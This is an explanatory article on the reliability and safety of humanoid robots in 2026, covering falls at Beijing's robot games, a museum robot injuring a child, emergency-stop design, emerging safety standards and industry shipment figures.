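News outlets do not seem to have reported any other live acrobatic routine by an H2-X, successful or not, by early December 2026. Displays at the same conference also included guidance functions for the G1 and H2-X, according to a photo caption in Global Times. The robot may have completed the flip in rehearsal, or earlier in the day, without anyone posting a clip. If so, the public record of one failure in one attempt makes it look less reliable than it is.

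### Falls and records in the same year

Other robots provide more data. The second World Humanoid Robot Games took place in Beijing's speed skating hall from 22 to 26 August 2026, with 666 teams, more than 2,000 robots and 51 events. A reporter for the Hubei news outlet 极目新闻 watched the eight heats of the 400 metres for large robots and described each in *机器人运动会上演花式摔倒* (2026).

In the first heat, a robot fell after the last bend, gave off sparks and did not finish. The only runner in the second heat fell before leaving the first bend, and staff removed it. The only runner in the third fell before the third bend and tore the track. After urgent repairs, apparently to the track, a robot from the Tiangong (天工) team ran the fourth heat in 39.7 seconds. The previous year's record was 88.03 seconds, and no person has ever run the distance as fast as the robot.

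Most of the later runners finished. One robot in the fifth heat stayed on the starting line until the other two runners came round again, apparently because it had not detected the starting gun. In the eighth heat, a robot fell, got up and completed the race, then ran into equipment behind the finish and broke apart.

Robots fell in four of the eight heats on the same evening that one of them more than halved the record. These falls make the accident in Hangzhou look fairly ordinary and the sparks that some people thought they saw there a little more plausible, though a sprint is a different test from a flip.

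A Unitree robot also had trouble in Beijing. During the warm-up, it was running at high speed when it failed to slow down, hit a padded electrical box and fell with sparks coming from its waist, as Kuai Keji reported in *运动会名场面！一机器人高速过弯刹不住撞上配电箱* (2026). *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint* (Mullick, 2026) identifies it as a Unitree H1. Teams use practice runs like this one partly to find such faults.

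Humanoid robots have also had successes. Tiangong Ultra won the 100-metre final for large robots in 8.64 seconds. In October, 110 humanoids set a Guinness record for synchronised dancing, Global Times reported. If each robot had a 1% chance of failing during the dance, all 110 would complete it only about a third of the time. If all of them did complete it without failing, we could be 95% confident that the failure rate for that dance on that floor was below about 2.7%. That would be good evidence about routine balance, but dancing is much gentler than a side flip, so it would tell us little about acrobatics.

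Longer deployments could provide even better figures. AgiBot has had more than 300 robots working eight hours a day at a theme park in Zhuhai since 24 September, according to 紫牛新闻's *中国人形机器人上半年出货量占全球比重约77.9%，IDC 报告* (2026), which reads like company promotion. That comes to about 2,400 robot-hours a day. A week's count of falls and repairs there would reveal more about reliability than the acrobatic videos do.

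### Why speed improves faster than dependability

A robot needs only one good run to set a record, so a record doesn't show how dependable the robot is across all its runs. A robot might take around 200 steps in a fast 400 metres. A robot guard that patrols for four hours at two steps a second takes 28,800. To have a 99% chance of finishing that patrol without a fall, it can fall at most about once every 2.9 million steps on average.

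Higher speed also makes mistakes more serious. The Tiangong robot averaged about 10.1 metres per second, compared with 4.5 for the old record. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a robot of the same weight has about five times as much energy to lose in a crash. It also needs about five times the sideways force to get round a given bend and five times the distance to stop at the same rate of braking. The record can therefore improve every year while the share of robots that reach the finish stays the same or falls.

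Rare failures are also hard to learn from. Engineers testing a controller that fails half the time see a failure every few minutes and can soon tell whether a change has helped. If it fails once in 1,000 attempts, they need about 1,000 attempts to see one failure and several thousand to measure an improvement. Simulation makes this much faster, and Lei and colleagues could run 8,192 simulated robots at once. But a simulator produces only the kinds of failure that someone has built into it, and those left out tend to be things like a loose bolt, an overheated motor or a fold in the mat.

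Dependability can still improve, and robots that now cross a room without trouble would have been impressive a few years ago. But new records are a poor guide to progress in reliability. *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (北京日报, 2026) quotes 鄂磊 (E Lei), who is responsible for standards at the Beijing innovation centre behind Tiangong and wants the next stage to turn fast running into steady work rather than push the limits further.

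### Failures that spread and a failure that never happened

Companies choose their best takes to publish, and the public is also selective, tending to share accidents. An uneventful warm-up lap by the H1 would have interested almost nobody, but Mullick reports that the clip of its crash went viral, with viewers joking about its inability to stop.

Selective sharing can make robots look much less reliable than they are. Suppose robots give 1,000 shows and fail in 1% of them. If people share every failure but only one success in a hundred, the public sees ten failures and about ten successes, so the robots appear to fail about half the time.

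Some footage of failures is also staged. A video that circulated in the summer of 2026 supposedly showed a robot in China losing control and hitting someone. The robot, a Unitree G1 running a Polish system, was an internet celebrity known in Chinese as 铁王Joko (roughly "Iron King Joko"). An Indonesian marketing team admitted that it had planned the scene, the Chinese outlet 新黄河 reported in *宇树机器人在中国“失控打人”？实为印尼团队营销表演* (2026).

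The evidence for the fall in Hangzhou is much stronger, because the robot fell before a large audience at a named event and several people filmed it. But the Indonesian video is a good reason to check where any clip comes from, including a promotional film, before counting it as evidence for or against robots.

### A child injured by a working robot

On 12 November 2025, a girl was visiting the science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province, with her kindergarten when a Unitree robot suddenly raised its leg and kicked her in the face. The kick knocked out several milk teeth and left a scar. The case became widely known only in August 2026, when 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News) published the most detailed account, *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026).

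Staff were testing the robot for a show that had not yet opened to the public. Local authorities said the staff had misjudged the safe distance. The company that runs the museum's services settled with the family on undisclosed terms, and the authorities said the parents were satisfied. The museum promised a full review of its safety risks. It opened its humanoid exhibit a month after the accident, and its Unitree robots were still performing there in August 2026, mostly dances and simple gestures.

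Nothing in this account suggests that the robot lost its balance or that a part broke, and it may have performed its kick as intended. If it was running a trained routine like those of Liao and colleagues, it had no camera images to react to. The only protection was the judgement of the people running the test, and they made a mistake.

A more reliable robot is not necessarily a safer one. Better balance would have helped the H2-X in Hangzhou but would not have protected the girl who was injured in Xiangyang. Enforcing the distance of two to three metres that Unitree advises for the H2-X would probably have prevented that injury. A barrier keeps people back more dependably than a notice, especially children.

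### Why an emergency stop is not enough

A conventional industrial robot is an arm bolted to the floor. When someone presses the emergency stop, the motors lose power, brakes hold the joints, and the arm stays where it is. A humanoid needs its motors running under continuous active control to stay upright. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, an article by Novanta, a components supplier that takes part in the standards work, identifies this as the special difficulty of such machines.

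If a standing humanoid loses all power, its knees fold or it topples. When a stiff, uniform body 1.8 m tall tips over from upright, its top hits the floor at √(3*gL*), where *L* is its height, or about 7.3 metres per second (26 km/h). A robot with limp joints would crumple and probably land more softly, but nobody could predict which way it would fall. In the car-lifting scene of the H2-X video, cutting the power could also drop the car on the person underneath.

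Each alternative has a weakness. Freezing upright requires working motors and a sound controller, and a fault in one of them may be the reason for the stop. Squatting or kneeling is safer once the robot is down, but takes a second or more. Locking the joints with brakes prevents a collapse, but a push can still tip the rigid robot over. A fall controller like the one by Meng and colleagues helps protect the robot, but it would also have to avoid bystanders.

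A sensible design would probably combine a separate, simple safety computer that can make the robot kneel, brakes or dampers that let it sink slowly if the power fails, and padding for cases the other two don't cover. The robot would still need clear space around it because it can't stop instantly.

### What the safety standards cover

Engineers have written safety rules for industrial robots for decades, but those rules are meant for machines that stay upright by themselves and workplaces without visitors. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that the adaptation of key safety standards was lagging behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, including ways to handle falls and hardware faults, while far fewer dealt with standards.

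| Standard | What it covers | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 | Safety of industrial robots, but not where the public has access | Current since 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Safety of industrial mobile robots that balance actively | Committee draft in June |
| ISO standard for legged locomotion | Performance on stairs, slopes and obstacles | Published by September |
| Six Chinese national standards | Perception, planning, movement, manipulation and simulated tests | Published, in force from April 2027 |

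The most relevant of these for a humanoid is ISO 25785-1. Work on it began in July 2025, according to Novanta. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) says the draft covers robots with any number of legs, wheels and arms, but only in an industrial environment. A related ISO draft for other mobile robots defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access. That definition would not include a museum hall full of kindergarten children or the street where a guardian robot is supposed to shield someone from a knife. ISO has had a separate standard for personal care robots since 2014, but it predates today's acrobatic humanoids.

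Rescue work doesn't fit the draft well either. On its page for the planned European version, *prEN ISO 25785-1*, the German standards institute DIN lists hazards that the document doesn't cover, including extreme climates, underground use and potentially explosive surroundings. The last of these could well include a crashed car leaking petrol.

The ISO standard for legged locomotion, whose development Chinese experts led, deals with how well a robot performs, so a robot could score well on it and still kick a bystander. The standard covers both flat ground and stairs because the same robot may walk well on one and badly on the other, as the broadcaster CCTV explained in *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布* (2026). It also covers perception and decisions in tasks such as inspection and search. In *为全球机器人产业贡献“中国方案”* (2026), 乔波 (Qiao Bo), who convenes the ISO study group on legged robots, told 经济日报 (Economic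 Daily) that assessment could now rest on data instead of impressions and videos. According to the same article, the Games in Beijing already used the test methods for scoring.

China's six national standards include more concrete numbers. A robot should be able to walk at least 1 metre per second on flat ground, and pick up rigid objects with one arm at least 90% of the time, or 85% for soft and fragile ones. It should update its information about its own body at least 200 times a second and recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds. E Lei describes these values as minimums. According to RFID世界网's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026), the standards are recommendations, so manufacturers can probably sell robots that don't meet them.

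The most important safety limit is a recommended top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, about half of strolling pace. At that speed, a 70 kg robot carries only about 9 joules of kinetic energy. But limiting walking speed does not limit how fast a robot can kick, so it would not have protected the girl in Xiangyang. The limit would also make a robot guardian very slow. A robot standing three metres from a child would need six seconds to reach the child, and a car at 10 km/h travels about 17 metres in that time.

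### What a guard or rescuer would have to demonstrate

Unitree has worked on part of the problem. On 7 September 2026, six weeks before the H2-X video, it released a film of what it called the first fully autonomous fighting by humanoids, using a model, UnifoLM-X2-1.0, that predicts and plans in real time. The technology site 钛媒体 reported this in *宇树科技：首次实现人形机器人全自主搏击* (2026). If the model works as Unitree describes, a robot that reacts to a knife attack by itself is less far-fetched than the staged scene alone would suggest. But a robot guard would also have to determine whether there is an opponent at all, which is already settled in a fight.

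That decision has to be extremely reliable because attacks are rare. Suppose a guard robot sees 1,000 people a day and mistakes one in 1,000 of them for an attacker. It would tackle about one innocent person a day, perhaps for years before it met a real attacker. To show that the error rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million encounters without a mistake. One robot would take more than eight years to collect them, but 100 robots could do it in a month. During the test, the robots could record their decisions without acting on them.

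A robot's ability to intervene physically has to be tested in live trials. Showing that it succeeds at least nine times out of ten takes 29 successes in a row. Testers should vary the place, the light, the floor and the attacker's behaviour without telling the robot's operators in advance. A fair test would count any injury to the protected person as a failure, including one caused by the robot. By that standard, the rescue of the child dummy in the video might have failed.

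The robot should also stay standing when someone shoves it, and get up and carry on after a fall. A rescue robot would need to hold a real car steady for minutes, then lower it safely after a simulated motor failure. None of these tests requires a flip, and a robot that lands every flip could still fail them.

### Who buys humanoids now

Most buyers have not needed that level of proof. Worldwide shipments reached nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, up 432% from a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC in IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). China accounted for more than 19,000 of them. The market was worth over US$740 million, or about US$30,000 per robot. Revenue grew more slowly than shipments, so the average price must have fallen by about a fifth.

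Most shipments still go to research and education, performances, and government data centres where people collect training data for robots. Their combined share was 69%, down from 83.8% in 2025 as a whole. These customers can usually keep people at a distance from the robots.

Other research firms' counts differ but show the same pattern. Smart Analytics Global put total shipments at about 19,100, including some 5,900 from Unitree, according to 第一财经's *机构称中国机器人全球出货量占比超七成，上半年智元出货量超宇树* (2026). Counterpoint counted more than 22,000, including over 7,000 from Unitree. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026) gives the firm's breakdown by use, with more than 60% for entertainment, education and data collection, about 19% for guiding visitors and shoppers, 13% for manufacturing and 5% for logistics. That leaves at most about 3% for everything else, including any robots that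 work as guards or rescuers.

The shift towards shops and factories should help, because businesses that pay for work will count the interruptions. Reliability will also matter more as the number of robots grows. IDC expects shipments of more than 750,000 humanoid robots in 2030, about 15 times the current annual rate. If that many robots each worked eight hours a day and fell once every 1,000 hours, they would fall a total of 6,000 times a day.

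### Wang's test and his changing forecasts

Wang Xingxing expects robots to become broadly useful when they can complete 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings from spoken instructions alone, according to 太平洋汽车网's *王兴兴:犯的最大错误是还不够相信AI GPT-6加速身智能到来* (2026).

Wang's test demands far more versatility than a rehearsed flip, but it is a lenient test of dependability. A robot could pass while failing one task in five in the settings it handles well and every task in the rest, for an overall success rate of 64%. That may be good enough for a robot that tidies shelves, if a person can step in, but a guardian robot that passed could still be useless or dangerous in an emergency.

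In August, Wang thought the turning point would take two to three years at best and five or ten at worst. On 12 October, at an industrial fair, he said it might come within one or two years. His estimate changed after OpenAI released GPT-6, which Unitree had tried on its robots with good results. He thought GPT-6's successor might remove the remaining bottleneck in 2027. He also said his biggest mistake of the past decade or so had been to trust AI too little.

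On the day of the fall Wang was slightly more cautious again, forecasting one to two years or two to three, according to 观察者网. Within about two months, he has dropped his most pessimistic estimates. He runs a listed company whose share price depends on such hopes, but he also sees test results that outsiders don't, and the rapid progress of AI models gives him a serious reason to revise his forecasts. A better model would mainly help a robot understand instructions and plan its actions, but it would not make the knees stronger, and Unitree would still have to run the 300 flips.
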